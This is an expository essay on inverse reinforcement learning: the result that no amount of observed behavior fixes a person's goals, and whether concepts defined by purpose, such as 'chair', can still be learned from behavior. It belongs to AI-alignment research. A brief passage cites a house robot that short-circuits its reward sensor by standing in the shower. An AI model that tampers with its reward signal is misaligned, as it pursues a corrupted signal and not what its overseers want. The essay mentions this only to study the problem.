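# Does the ambiguity of inferring human goals from behavior extend to learning functional concepts?

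## Goals, behavior and concepts defined by purpose

People routinely explain behavior by goals, such as when they say that somebody carries an umbrella to stay dry. Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that uses algorithms to infer what a person or other agent wants from a record of what they do. Its known weakness is that the same behavior fits many different goals. This problem may extend to concepts, because many ordinary ones seem to depend on what people want. A weed is a plant that a gardener doesn't want, and a medicine is something people take to get better. If no amount of observation can establish what people want, perhaps it cannot establish which plants are weeds either.

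### Policy, reward and planner

An office worker, Ruth, passes a tin of biscuits on the way to her desk. She takes a biscuit if the tin is open and walks on if it is shut. That rule is her *policy*, meaning what she does in each situation. A full policy covers all of her behavior, including what she would do in situations that have not yet come up and what she would say if a colleague asked her about biscuits.

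The policy comes from a reward function and a planner, neither of which anyone can observe directly. A *reward function* assigns each action in each situation a number for how much the agent wants it. A *planner* is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, including all the agent's errors and biases. In Ruth's simple case, a faultless planner would pick whichever action has the higher number. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the relation as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. A planner and a reward function are a *compatible pair* if together they produce exactly the observed policy.

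Ruth's policy has more than one compatible pair. Here are two, with invented numbers:

| What Ruth wants | Tin open: take / walk on | Tin shut: take / walk on | Her planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biscuits, though not enough to open a tin | 0.5 / 0 | −0.2 / 0 | Picks the higher number |
| To lose weight | −0.5 / 0 | −0.5 / 0 | Picks the higher number, unless food is in plain sight; then she takes it |

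In both rows, Ruth takes a biscuit if the tin is open and doesn't if it is shut. But a colleague who wants to help her would leave the tin open if she wants biscuits and close it if she wants to lose weight.

### What inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the aim of inverse reinforcement learning as recovering a reward function from expert demonstrations, each a sequence of situations and actions. The obvious alternative, called behavior cloning, is to copy the demonstrator's policy directly. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, sought the reward instead because they thought reinforcement learning might serve as a model of how humans and animals learn, and because they wanted a reward function for building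 an agent that succeeds at a given task. They also observed that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behavior than the policy is. Knowing what Ruth wants would help when somebody brings in a cake, but a copy of her policy toward tins would not.

Inferring reward from behavior requires an assumption about how people plan. The usual assumption is that they choose optimally, or *noisily* optimally, meaning that they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human errors are not random in this way. People are systematically impatient, forgetful and short-sighted, and a method that models errors only as noise will treat an error somebody repeats every day as a preference. From a month of watching Ruth eat biscuits, such a method would infer that she loves them, which may be true but can't be established from her behavior alone.

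Both the textbook and the review call the problem ill-posed, since many reward functions lead to the same behavior. The ambiguity may come from having too little data, or it may remain however much data there is. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. The bias of a coin is identifiable, since a hundred tosses leave it uncertain but a million nearly settle it. Two whole numbers are not identifiable from their sum alone. If they add up to ten, hearing the total again, or from a more reliable witness, doesn't help determine either number.

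Inverse reinforcement learning has both kinds of ambiguity. If an agent is known to plan perfectly, watching it act in a sufficiently rich class of environments determines its reward function up to a harmless choice of scale, so the ambiguity in any single environment comes from a shortage of data. Armstrong and Mindermann consider agents whose rationality is unknown. They prove that the reward function remains unidentifiable even if the observer has perfect knowledge of the human's policy and the environment. Such an observer can already predict everything the human will do, so more observation wouldn't help. Narrowing down the reward function requires a *normative assumption* about what counts as rational, or as a plausible goal, which observation cannot supply. Asking Ruth what she wants does not avoid this, because her answer is also behavior, and somebody still has to assume that she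 answers sincerely and knows what she wants.

We can learn something about a quantity even when the data don't identify it. If two whole numbers add up to ten, we don't know which numbers they are, but we know they are either both even or both odd. A fact that holds under every solution that fits the data is an *invariant*. For goals and behavior, an invariant is whatever stays the same under every compatible pair. Eating biscuits is good for Ruth by her own standards under only one of her two pairs, but biscuits are something she eats under both.

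### Concepts, extensions and three ways to be a chair

Philosophers and psychologists use the word "concept" in many ways. The relevant concepts here are roughly those that a single word expresses, such as BIRD, as opposed to BIRDS THAT EAT REDDISH WORMS IN THE EARLY MORNING HOURS. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, call these lexical concepts. The *extension* of a concept is the set of things that fall under it. For many concepts, this set has no sharp boundary. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, notes that "chair" and "vegetable" are stock examples of vague nouns. A learner can therefore recover the extension of "chair" without drawing a line that people themselves do not draw. It only needs to agree with them on the clear cases and be unsure roughly where they are unsure.

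A *functional concept* groups things by what they are for or what people use them to do. Many of these things are artifacts, which philosophers standardly define as objects that somebody made intentionally for a purpose. But some are not, since nobody makes weeds on purpose, and a shell from the beach can serve as a paperweight without any alteration. Words for artifacts can also describe something other than function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* contrasts "flashlight" and "frying pan", which are named for their function, with "tripod", which is named for its shape.

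To say that a chair is "for sitting on" leaves open what makes it so, and there are at least three candidates:

- *Use criterion*: a thing is a chair if people in fact sit on it.
- *Goal criterion*: a thing is a chair if sitting on it would serve people's reward better than not sitting on it.
- *Design criterion*: a thing is a chair if its maker intended it for sitting on.

Suppose a workshop makes a chair-shaped plant stand, and a café's customers sit on it every day even though it hurts their backs. It is a chair by the use criterion, since people sit on it. It is not a chair by the design criterion, since its maker meant it for plants, or by the goal criterion, since the customers would be better off standing.

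There are arguments for both design and use. In favor of design, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Unnatural Categories*, notes that if two rocks were identical down to the molecule, people might call one a chair and the other a rock shaped like a chair, depending on whether somebody had carved it. The psychologist Paul Bloom defends a related view. Against use, he argues that flatirons would not be doorstops even if every one in existence were holding a door open right now. In favor of use, the philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues that when people have stopped using a kind of artifact for its maker's purpose, the users' concept seems decisive. Use also matters to archaeologists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can learn as much about a culture from a sharp shell that somebody picked up and scraped hides with as from a flint scraper made for the job.

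The goal criterion has fewer declared supporters, but it comes closest to explaining why people use such concepts at all. A walker who wants to rest on a steep path cares whether sitting on a flat boulder would be a relief, much more than who made it or whether anyone has sat there before. The goal criterion is also the only one of the three that explicitly refers to reward, so the difficulty of inferring goals affects it most clearly. The design criterion also refers to a mental state, but only to what one maker intended for one object.

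### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A learner might avoid this difficulty if concepts were out in the world for any competent observer to find. This is roughly the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which John Wentworth (2021) put forward in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* as part of research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The hypothesis has three parts. First, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much smaller than a full description of it. Second, these small summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language. Third, a wide variety of minds and learning machines will arrive at approximately the same summaries. Wentworth illustrates the first part with a box of bouncing balls. Chaos soon erases all information about their starting positions and velocities except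 conserved quantities, so an observer needs to track only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly empirical and still to be tested.

It is easy to see how this might work for gases and trees, and artifacts are no great obstacle either. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long examination of Wentworth's program, says that cars are probably natural abstractions in the same way that trees are. The hard cases are concepts whose boundaries depend on what people want. A summary of a chair's physical properties might include its height, its weight and the load it can bear, but not that it is for sitting on, which is a fact about the chair and people together. In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reader argues that a human concept can be recovered from the world only if it depends mostly on the thing itself,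 and not on the evolutionary or cultural history of the people who hold it. The reader finds this believable for "tree" and much less so for "justice". Another reader brings up American law, under which landowners once controlled the air above their land to an indefinite height. The law changed after the airplane arrived. The reader suggests that the concept of landownership had always served certain purposes, and that people redrew it when it got in the way of fast travel, which they also valued.

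Purposes can enter into classification in two ways. First, the best grouping can depend on the purposes of the person classifying. In AXRP's episode 15, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth says that a whale is on the edge of both the fish cluster and the mammal cluster, and that someone studying body shapes does better to group it with fish, while someone studying genomes or metabolism does better to group it with mammals. Second, with functional concepts, the purposes are part of the subject matter. An alien zoologist with no interest in sitting would still have to take account of human sitting to sort chairs from plant stands.

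Wentworth replies that values influence which abstractions people choose but not which ones are available. An alien indifferent to everything on the Earth's surface would have no concept of a tree. But on this view, any two minds that do think about trees will mean the same thing, because there is no continuous range of almost-tree concepts for minds with slightly different values to choose from. Chan and colleagues include this claim in their account of the hypothesis, but they allow that the best abstraction may vary slightly with a mind's values and surroundings. They say the hypothesis requires only that this variation be small. If that is right, a learner can work out what people mean by "chair" by finding out which of a limited number of candidates they are using. This should take far less information than a complete account of what they want would.

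### Can the extension survive if the goals do not?

If observers cannot infer people's goals from their behavior, can they still infer from it which things fall under a concept that depends on those goals?

Functional concepts may be learnable even when human goals are ambiguous, because deciding what falls under them requires only coarse information about goals. To recognize a chair, one needs to know that chairs are for sitting on, but not how much people value sitting compared with sleeping or how well they look after their backs. Any reasonable account of human behavior will include what chairs are for. The essay *What is a Tool?* (2024) supports a similar view with a common experience. A person who is baffled by a gadget sees somebody use it once and immediately understands what it is for. Different people who see the same use tend to reach the same conclusion, without first working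 out everything the user wants. The essay explains this by proposing that people's plans break down into similar subproblems, such as getting a screw out, and that a single demonstration is enough to connect the object to the right one. It also concedes that nobody has shown why different minds should arrive at the same subproblems, calling this "a wide-open problem".

Yudkowsky's own paperclip example supports the same conclusion. When people are unsure whether an odd object is a paperclip, they try it on some papers. The test is easy because paperclips are far removed from anything people value for its own sake. If coarse facts like whether the object holds papers together are the same under every set of goals that fits the behavior, just as two whole numbers that add up to ten are always both even or both odd, then the ambiguity about goals is real but doesn't make the concept ambiguous.

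The worry is that behavior can leave even coarse information about goals undetermined. On both accounts of Ruth, a biscuit is food, in the sense of something she eats, but it is a treat only if she wants biscuits. If she wants to lose weight, it is a temptation she would be better off without. Her behavior does not settle which account is right, even though they differ here by only one bit of information.

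Yudkowsky gives another example, in which one poison destroys a kidney and a second destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing. People call the brain poison fatal and the kidney poison merely dangerous, although both destroy an organ, because they care more about brains. Yudkowsky calls a category *unnatural* when its boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws it, and even "paperclip" can become one. Suppose engineers train a machine to tell paperclips from staples, and it agrees with them about every example. Given the goal of making paperclips, it then makes them the size of molecules, a case nobody had considered. Testing whether these hold paper together doesn't settle whether they count as paperclips if the engineers valued paperclips for their own sake. The machine could ask the engineers, but it would need the right concepts of asking and of a sincere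 answer.

The ambiguity stops short of functional concepts only if membership requirements can be stated in terms that every compatible pair shares. "People sit on it" looks like a promising candidate, but even a small change, to "people are better off sitting on it", adds an assumption about what people want.

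## What behavior cannot reveal about goals

Ruth's behavior would still fit more than one pair if we watched her for longer. In a 2018 paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, whatever a person does, every possible reward function belongs to some pair that fits the behavior.

### The theorem and its proof

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a series of decisions, with the reward left out. It consists of a set of situations, a finite set of actions, a starting situation, and the probability of moving from one situation to another after each action. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. Policies are deterministic, so they pick exactly one action in each situation. This loses little generality, because a situation can include the whole history that led up to it. A planner is any function from reward functions to policies, so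 it specifies what the person would do given any goals, not only the goals they have.

The observer knows the environment and the whole policy. Theorem 1 has two halves:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce at all, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first half, let p be the planner that turns every reward function into π. The second half restates what it means for a planner to be able to produce a policy. Behavior therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only planners that could never produce that behavior.

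A proof this short invites the suspicion of a trick, since surely nobody has a planner that ignores what they want. That is very likely true, but the observer didn't learn it from the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann make the point with probabilities. To work out how likely a policy is given a reward function, one has to consider each planner in turn and weight it by how likely people are to have it:

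P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summing over all planners p.

Without the weights P(p), the sum is undefined, and the behavior is not evidence for or against any reward. They regard this as an instance of David Hume's argument that facts about what is do not imply what ought to be without a further assumption.

### One visitor and four objects

The theorem does not depend only on strange planners. Suppose a tired visitor to a botanical garden comes across a chair, a tree stump, a chair with a hidden crack, and a cactus, one after another. She can sit on each or pass it by, and she sits on all but the cactus.

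The obvious account is that she wants to rest and doesn't want to fall or be pricked. In this account, sitting has a reward of +1 for the chair and the stump and −1 for the cracked chair and the cactus, and passing has a reward of 0. Her planner picks the action with the higher reward but overlooks cracks, so it treats the cracked chair like a sound one. This reward and planner are the intended pair, one of the five below. The five follow a list of candidates that Armstrong gives for people in general in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*. Each cell shows the reward for sitting, then the reward for passing.

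| Pair | Chair | Stump | Cracked chair | Cactus | Planner | Her mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Picks the higher number, overlooking cracks | 1 |
| Intended, negated twice | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Picks the lower number, overlooking cracks | 3 |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Sits, sits, sits and passes, whatever the numbers | 0 |
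| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Picks the higher number | 0 |
| Greedy, negated twice | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Picks the lower number | 4 |

All five pairs produce the same behavior. Under the intended pair, sitting on the chair or the stump scores 1 and passing scores 0, so she sits. She mistakes the cracked chair for a sound one, so she expects a score of 1 and sits there too. Sitting on the cactus scores −1, so she passes it by.

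The second pair reverses both the reward and the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner p by −p(R) = p(−R), so with any reward it does what p would do with the opposite one. Applied to −R, it does what p does with R, because the two minus signs cancel. On this account the visitor dislikes sitting on chairs and stumps, wants to sit on cacti and broken furniture, and reliably does the opposite of what would please her. The one exception is the cracked chair, which she would like to sit on. She sits on it only because she mistakes it for a sound chair, which she would hate.

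The indifferent pair uses the planner from the proof of Theorem 1. The visitor wants nothing, and her planner produces the observed behavior whatever the reward function is. In the greedy pair, the reward function copies the policy, giving 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. A greedy planner, which takes the highest immediate reward without looking ahead, must then make the same choices she did. Under this pair, she made no mistake about the cracked chair, because she wanted to sit on it. The fifth pair reverses both the reward function and the planner of the greedy pair, so every choice she makes is the worse one by her own reward function.

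The number of mistakes in the last column ranges from zero to four. Knowing how often she errs could narrow the list, but an error is a mismatch between what she does and what she wants, so counting her errors requires already knowing what she wants. The pairs also differ in which objects count as good for her to sit on, which matters for any concept defined by what is good for her to sit on.

### Why further observation does not help

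If we showed the visitor the crack, she would presumably walk past the chair. That would seem to prove that she never wanted to sit on a cracked chair and just hadn't noticed the crack.

But the full policy already includes what she does after somebody points out the crack, and each of the five pairs extends to cover it. The greedy reward gives 1 for sitting on a cracked chair she believes is sound and 1 for passing up a chair she knows is cracked. This seems a perverse thing to want, since the chair is just as likely to collapse either way. Rejecting this reward requires assuming that what people want from a chair doesn't depend on what they know about it. That assumption is sensible, but no amount of observation could establish it.

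Researchers had known of other ambiguities at least since Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the causes into two groups and called the first representational. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change an agent's preferences, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 express the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They compare this to counting money in dollars or in cents. They also include in this group the reward function that is the same everywhere, because it makes any behavior optimal.

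The second group, which they call experimental, arises because one environment may not force the agent to reveal a preference. If a garden has only chairs and cacti, the visitor's behavior there can't show how she ranks chairs against stumps. In a subtler version, somebody credits her for arriving at each spot and takes the credit back, with interest, when she leaves. The payments cancel out along any route, so they change the reward function without giving her a reason to change her route. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that, for an agent that chooses noisily in a known way, schemes of this kind are the only ambiguity left in a single known environment.

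Changing the environment can resolve experimental ambiguity. If the paths in the garden change, the credits no longer cancel, and the visitor's new route shows whether they were part of her reward. Amin and Singh show that a learner free to design the environments needs only a small number of them to recover the reward up to a choice of units, provided it isn't constant. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch work out when a noisy agent's reward is recoverable. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states that two environments are enough to determine it up to a constant if their responses to actions differ enough.

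These solutions all require knowing the planner. If the agent is known to be optimal, its behavior in each new environment rules out the reward functions under which that behavior would be a mistake. If the agent might be making mistakes, the same behavior rules out nothing, and every reward function remains a candidate. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat their ambiguity as a third, worse kind. The difference between rewards of 1 to 4 and rewards of 0 to 1 is harmless, but a reward function and its negative represent opposite goals.

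Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success, while an observer sees only the choices. If the user misperceives outcomes at a fixed rate, the observer can't detect it. For example, a user might mistake half of all failures for successes. If this user's option succeeds 40% of the time, they behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 70% of the time. No method that uses only the choices can reliably do better than guessing which of the two users made them.

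The observer can do better by interfering. Suppose it makes the user's favorite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, but a user with strong confirmation bias, who discounts failures of anything they already believe in, keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the user starts out confident enough, then after a long enough run of failures the observer can use the next choice to distinguish the two types with an arbitrarily small chance of error. The same test can be useless for detecting a fixed misperception. A user whose only error is mistaking successes for failures sees forced failures correctly, just as an unbiased user does.

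This helps an observer who knows only part of the policy and has reason to think that the user is one of these two types. Theorem 1 still applies, because how a person responds to a run of failures is part of their policy, and somebody who likes choosing the failing option would look like a biased user. The observer excludes that person only by assuming that there are just two types.

Looking inside a person's head may not settle what they want either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want to win the money, or she may want to lose it to her opponent, Bob, to flatter him. In this situation the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. If she estimates her chances from the cards, she expects to win, and calling suggests that she wants the money. If she goes by Bob's confident manner, she expects to lose, and calling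 suggests that she wants to flatter Bob. A printout of her decision procedure could settle which it is, but only if its variables mean what their labels suggest. Brain states have no labels, so an observer would first have to decide which ones represent the cards and which represent Bob.

### What a machine risks by acting on an inferred reward

A machine can predict the visitor's behavior without knowing her reward function, since all five pairs give the same predictions. But if it acts on her behalf without knowing that function, it may serve her badly. The usual measure of how badly is *regret*, the difference between the most reward it could have obtained for her and the reward it did obtain.

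Armstrong and Mindermann take their bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines with unreliable reward signals. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot could ignore that reading and bake cakes instead, but for all it knows, the reading for cakes is the faulty one. An observer of human behavior has a similar problem, because an unknown planner distorts how the person's behavior reflects their reward.

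The bound is that for any policy π the machine might follow,

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R),

where the maximum on the left runs over all reward functions R, and the one on the right runs over all reward functions and all policies π′. In words, there is always some reward function under which the machine does at least half as badly as it is possible to do.

The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. Let M and m be the highest and lowest total rewards that any policy can obtain under R. If the machine's policy obtains V under R, its regret is M − V. Under −R every total changes sign, so the best possible total is −m, the machine obtains −V, and its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. Choosing the R for which M − m is largest gives the bound.

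Suppose a machine repeatedly chooses between a chair and a cactus to bring a visitor as a seat. Under the intended pair, the chair is worth 1 and the cactus −1, while the double negation swaps these values. If the machine always brings the chair, its regret each time is 0 under the intended pair and 2 under the double negation, where 2 is the largest possible loss. If it alternates between the chair and the cactus, it averages 0 under both, for an average regret of 1. Alternating therefore has the lowest worst-case regret, but that regret is still half the largest possible loss. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates the bound with a similar case, in which an agent moves between two states, only one of which is worth anything, and can do no better than alternate.

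In the worst case, a machine that fully commits to an inferred reward has more than half the maximum regret. The best policy for R is the worst policy for −R, so if the machine has the sign wrong, it does as much damage as it can. Copying the visitor is not safe either, because the lower bound of half the maximum regret applies to every policy, including hers.

The bound concerns the worst case and gives no reason to think that case is likely. Most people would consider the second pair absurd and bring her the chair rather than the cactus, and they would be right to. But they would be relying on a judgment about which planners people tend to have, that is, on the weights P(p), which behavior does not supply.

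### How people manage to agree

Some readers of Armstrong's post thought this judgment was easy to supply. One described picking up a knife and making a sandwich. Accounts that reverse a person's goals would imply that the reader had really wanted to be stabbed, and one such example seems enough to rule them out. The reader concluded that the result was not a strong argument against inverse reinforcement learning, because many natural assumptions are available.

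Armstrong agreed that a few obvious constraints would eliminate all the strange pairs in the post, but not that they would leave a reasonable reward function. The space of reward functions is enormous, and excluding any particular one provides at most one bit of information. The reader replied that each constraint excludes large swaths of the space at once. They did not settle how much one has to assume. Armstrong's position is the more cautious one for a machine that needs the whole reward function, because many wrong answers remain after the absurd ones are excluded. The reader's few constraints might be much more useful to a learner that needs only coarse information about goals.

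One normative assumption mentioned in the post *Normative assumptions* is that people's stated regrets are accurate. Suppose the cracked chair collapses and the visitor says she wishes she hadn't sat on it. If she is right, the greedy pair is wrong, because under it she wants to sit there. The indifferent pair and the double negation of the intended pair are wrong too. The double negation of the greedy pair is still possible, since under it sitting on the cracked chair is also a mistake. We could exclude it by also assuming that she would have complained about the sound chair if sitting on it had been a mistake. As with Ruth's answers, her words are evidence for one pair over another only if we assume they are true.

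People make such assumptions constantly, mostly without noticing. They judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree, but not always. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior, and another study in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some participants in the second study changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Such differences among people who had seen the same behavior would be hard to explain if behavior alone determined the right account of it.

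The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people who agree about one another's goals can't have reached that agreement by observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a shared preference for simple explanations would not be enough either. They conclude that these people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn by observing anyone.

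## When the ambiguity reaches a concept's membership

An observer who can't determine the visitor's reward function might still work out which objects in the garden are chairs, if every explanation of her behavior implies the same set of chairs. Whether the explanations agree depends on what makes something a chair.

### When ambiguity does no harm

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that a learner often doesn't need to identify a reward function uniquely, because it doesn't matter which candidate is correct if they all lead to the same result in practice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) develops this idea at length. In its framework, a *data source* is a function f that takes a reward function and returns what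 the learner observes, such as the agent's policy. An *application* is a function g that takes a reward function and returns what the learner wants to know, such as the best action in each situation.

Each of these functions sorts the reward functions into groups, which Skalse and Abate call its *invariance partition*. Two reward functions are in the same group under f if they produce the same data, so that no amount of this data could separate them. They are in the same group under g if they lead to the same answer, so that confusing them does no harm. The application *tolerates* the ambiguity of the data if every group under f fits inside a single group under g. In symbols, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

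f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Suppose we know that a visitor plans faultlessly. She can sit on a bench, sit on the grass or stand, and she always takes the bench. Her rewards for the three might be 1, 0.5 and 0, or they might be 1, 0 and 0.5. A guide can still offer her the best option, because the bench comes first either way, but can't tell what her second choice would be. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if a faultless agent sometimes takes each option that ties for best, its behavior determines which policies are best for it. The behavior doesn't always determine how the agent ranks the other policies, except in an environment with one situation and two actions.

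A visitor who makes mistakes can reveal more. If we already understand how her choices are noisy, she will sometimes end up on the grass and sometimes standing, and whichever happens more often is her second choice. Skalse and Abate prove that, for two standard models of noisy choice, behavior determines the agent's ranking of all policies, at least in the environment where the learner observed the agent.

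If an application doesn't tolerate the ambiguity, processing the data further can't help, because anything the learner calculates from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data. Giving the learner a preference among the reward functions that fit the data doesn't help either. Suppose that R₁ and R₂ produce the same data but require different answers. The learner will settle on the same reward function whether the person's reward function is R₁ or R₂, so its answer will be wrong in at least one case. A preference may favor the right answer for a particular person, or even for most people, but the data can't guarantee that it does.

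A normative assumption, by contrast, rules out some reward functions in advance. If we know that the true reward function is not R₂, the learner no longer has to get that case right, and the application may tolerate whatever ambiguity remains.

### A test for extensions

Skalse and Abate build a particular planner into each data source. When the planner is also unknown, the framework has to cover pairs of a planner and a reward function. The short extension below is not theirs.

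Let the data source take a planner and a reward function and return the policy they produce, so that f(p, R) = p(R). Let g(p, R) be the concept's extension if that pair is the right account of the person, with the environment known and held fixed. Then an observer can recover the extension from a policy exactly when g(p, R) is the same for every pair compatible with that policy:

- If it is the same, the observer can take any compatible pair, however absurd, and read the extension off it.
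- If it is not, two compatible pairs give different extensions for the same policy. A method that uses only the policy and the environment must return the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

An extension that passes this test for every policy depends only on the policy and the environment, so it is a fact about behavior.

Statisticians use the same test. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) starts with a set of possibilities, a function that maps each one to what we know, and another that maps it to what we want to learn. The quantity we want to learn is identifiable at a given observation if it has the same value in every possibility that fits the observation. The paper distinguishes this from being identifiable at every possible observation. To adapt one of its examples, if we know only a number's square, we can identify the number when the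 square is 0, but not when it is 4. Similarly, one person's behavior might determine a concept's extension while another's leaves it open.

Economics has an even closer precedent. Economists traditionally infer that a shopper prefers one product to another if she buys the first when the second is available, which assumes that she noticed the second. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) drop this assumption. In their model, each possible account of a shopper combines her preferences with what she notices in each selection, much as an account of the visitor combines a reward function with a planner. They count a preference as revealed only if it is part of every account that fits her choices.

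One of their examples has a person whose choices form a circle. In terms of food, a diner picks soup over salad, salad over pie, and pie over soup, and when all three are on the menu she picks soup. Perhaps she likes pie best, then soup, then salad, but overlooks the pie whenever there is salad. Or perhaps she likes soup best, then salad, then pie, but overlooks the soup when pie is the only alternative. Pie's rank differs between the two accounts, but soup ranks above salad in both.

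If there are no limits on what she might overlook, even that much is uncertain, because she may have picked the soup without noticing anything else. Any choices then fit any preferences, as in Theorem 1. Masatlioglu and colleagues add one modest assumption, that removing an option she hadn't noticed doesn't change what she notices. She switches from soup to pie when the salad comes off the full menu, so given this assumption, she must have noticed the salad and preferred the soup. A diner whose choices are perfectly consistent reveals less, because she may be ranking every dish or noticing only the one she picks.

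### The four objects

The visitor to the botanical garden sat on everything but the cactus. The table lists five pairs compatible with this behavior and shows which objects are chairs under each pair, by the use criterion (she sits on the object) and by the goal criterion (the reward for sitting on it is higher than the reward for passing it).

| Pair | Use criterion | Goal criterion |
|---|---|---|
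| Intended | Chair, stump, cracked chair | Chair, stump |
| Intended, negated twice | Chair, stump, cracked chair | Cracked chair, cactus |
| Indifferent | Chair, stump, cracked chair | Nothing |
| Greedy | Chair, stump, cracked chair | Chair, stump, cracked chair |
| Greedy, negated twice | Chair, stump, cracked chair | Cactus |

The use criterion passes the test whichever five compatible pairs we choose, because every compatible pair produces her policy, which determines where she sits.

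The goal criterion fails, and her behavior doesn't narrow down the answer at all. The pairs in the table disagree about every object, since each of the four is good to sit on under exactly two of them. Four objects can form sixteen sets, counting the empty one, and other pairs supply the eleven missing from the table. For any given set, one such pair assigns 1 to sitting on a member, −1 to sitting on anything else and 0 to passing, and combines these rewards with the planner that produces her actual behavior whatever the rewards are.

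The design criterion concerns the maker, so the visitor's behavior doesn't bear on it. An observer could watch the maker instead, but if intending an object for sitting on is a matter of what the maker wants, Theorem 1 applies to the maker too. Behavior alone can't rule out that a carpenter who builds and sells chairs wanted only to use up some wood.

### Why one bit can be too much

No fact about the visitor's reward function alone is the same under every account of her behavior, unless it is true of all possible reward functions. This holds even for a fact as coarse as the yes-or-no answer that the goal criterion needs about each object.

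To see why, let g be any non-constant feature that depends only on the reward function. Then g has different values for some two reward functions, R₁ and R₂. By Theorem 1, each of these belongs to a pair compatible with the person's policy, whatever that policy is. So g has different values for two compatible pairs, and therefore fails the test.

This argument doesn't depend on how many values g can take. It applies equally to a complete list of rewards and to whether sitting on the stump is better than passing it. It even applies to whether the visitor wants anything at all, since under the indifferent pair she doesn't.

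An observer can recover some very detailed facts, such as the visitor's whole policy, which contains far more than one bit but is the same for every compatible pair. Whether a fact can be recovered depends on this invariance, not on how coarse the fact is. If two whole numbers add up to ten, for example, they must be both even or both odd, but the sum doesn't determine which, even though that is also only a single bit.

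*Hypothesis Testing over Observable Regimes in Singular Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction in statistics. A hypothesis about an identifiable quantity corresponds to a definite set of possible distributions of the data, but a hypothesis about an unidentifiable quantity may not. Similarly, "She sits on stumps" is true of some policies and false of others, but for every policy, one compatible pair makes the claim "Stumps are good for her to sit on" true and another makes it false.

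A criterion can mention goals and still pass the test if behavior alone determines what meets it. "Things she would choose to sit on, given what she wants and how she plans" refers to both the reward function and the planner, but it means the same as "things she would sit on".

Besides what she actually did, her policy includes what she would do after examining each object closely, and presumably she would then pass by the cracked chair. "Things she would sit on after a close look" therefore picks out the chair and the stump under every compatible pair. The goal criterion picks out the same two objects under the intended pair. An observer can recover this set without assuming anything about her goals, but needs such an assumption to conclude that its members are good for her to sit on.

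### What a weak assumption recovers

This argument depends on admitting planners that ignore or reverse what a person wants, and hardly anybody believes that people plan like that. Somebody who thinks coarse information is enough can therefore reply that we could recover it by assuming only that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, and equally good ones equally often. This assumption is very weak because it allows people to make any kind of mistake, as long as they still choose the better option more often.

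To allow for occasional mistakes, let a policy now give the probability of each action. Suppose the visitor sits on 88% of the chairs she comes to and passes the rest. Under the weak assumption, sitting must be better for her than passing, since she does it more often. Her behavior has identified the *sign* of her preference. It hasn't identified the size, as the most common model of noisy choice shows. In this model, known as Boltzmann rationality,

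P(sit) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is the reward for sitting minus the reward for passing, and β is her *choice sensitivity*, which measures how strongly differences in reward affect what she does. (The formula uses immediate rewards because the next object comes along whatever she does. In general, d would also include the later consequences of each action.)

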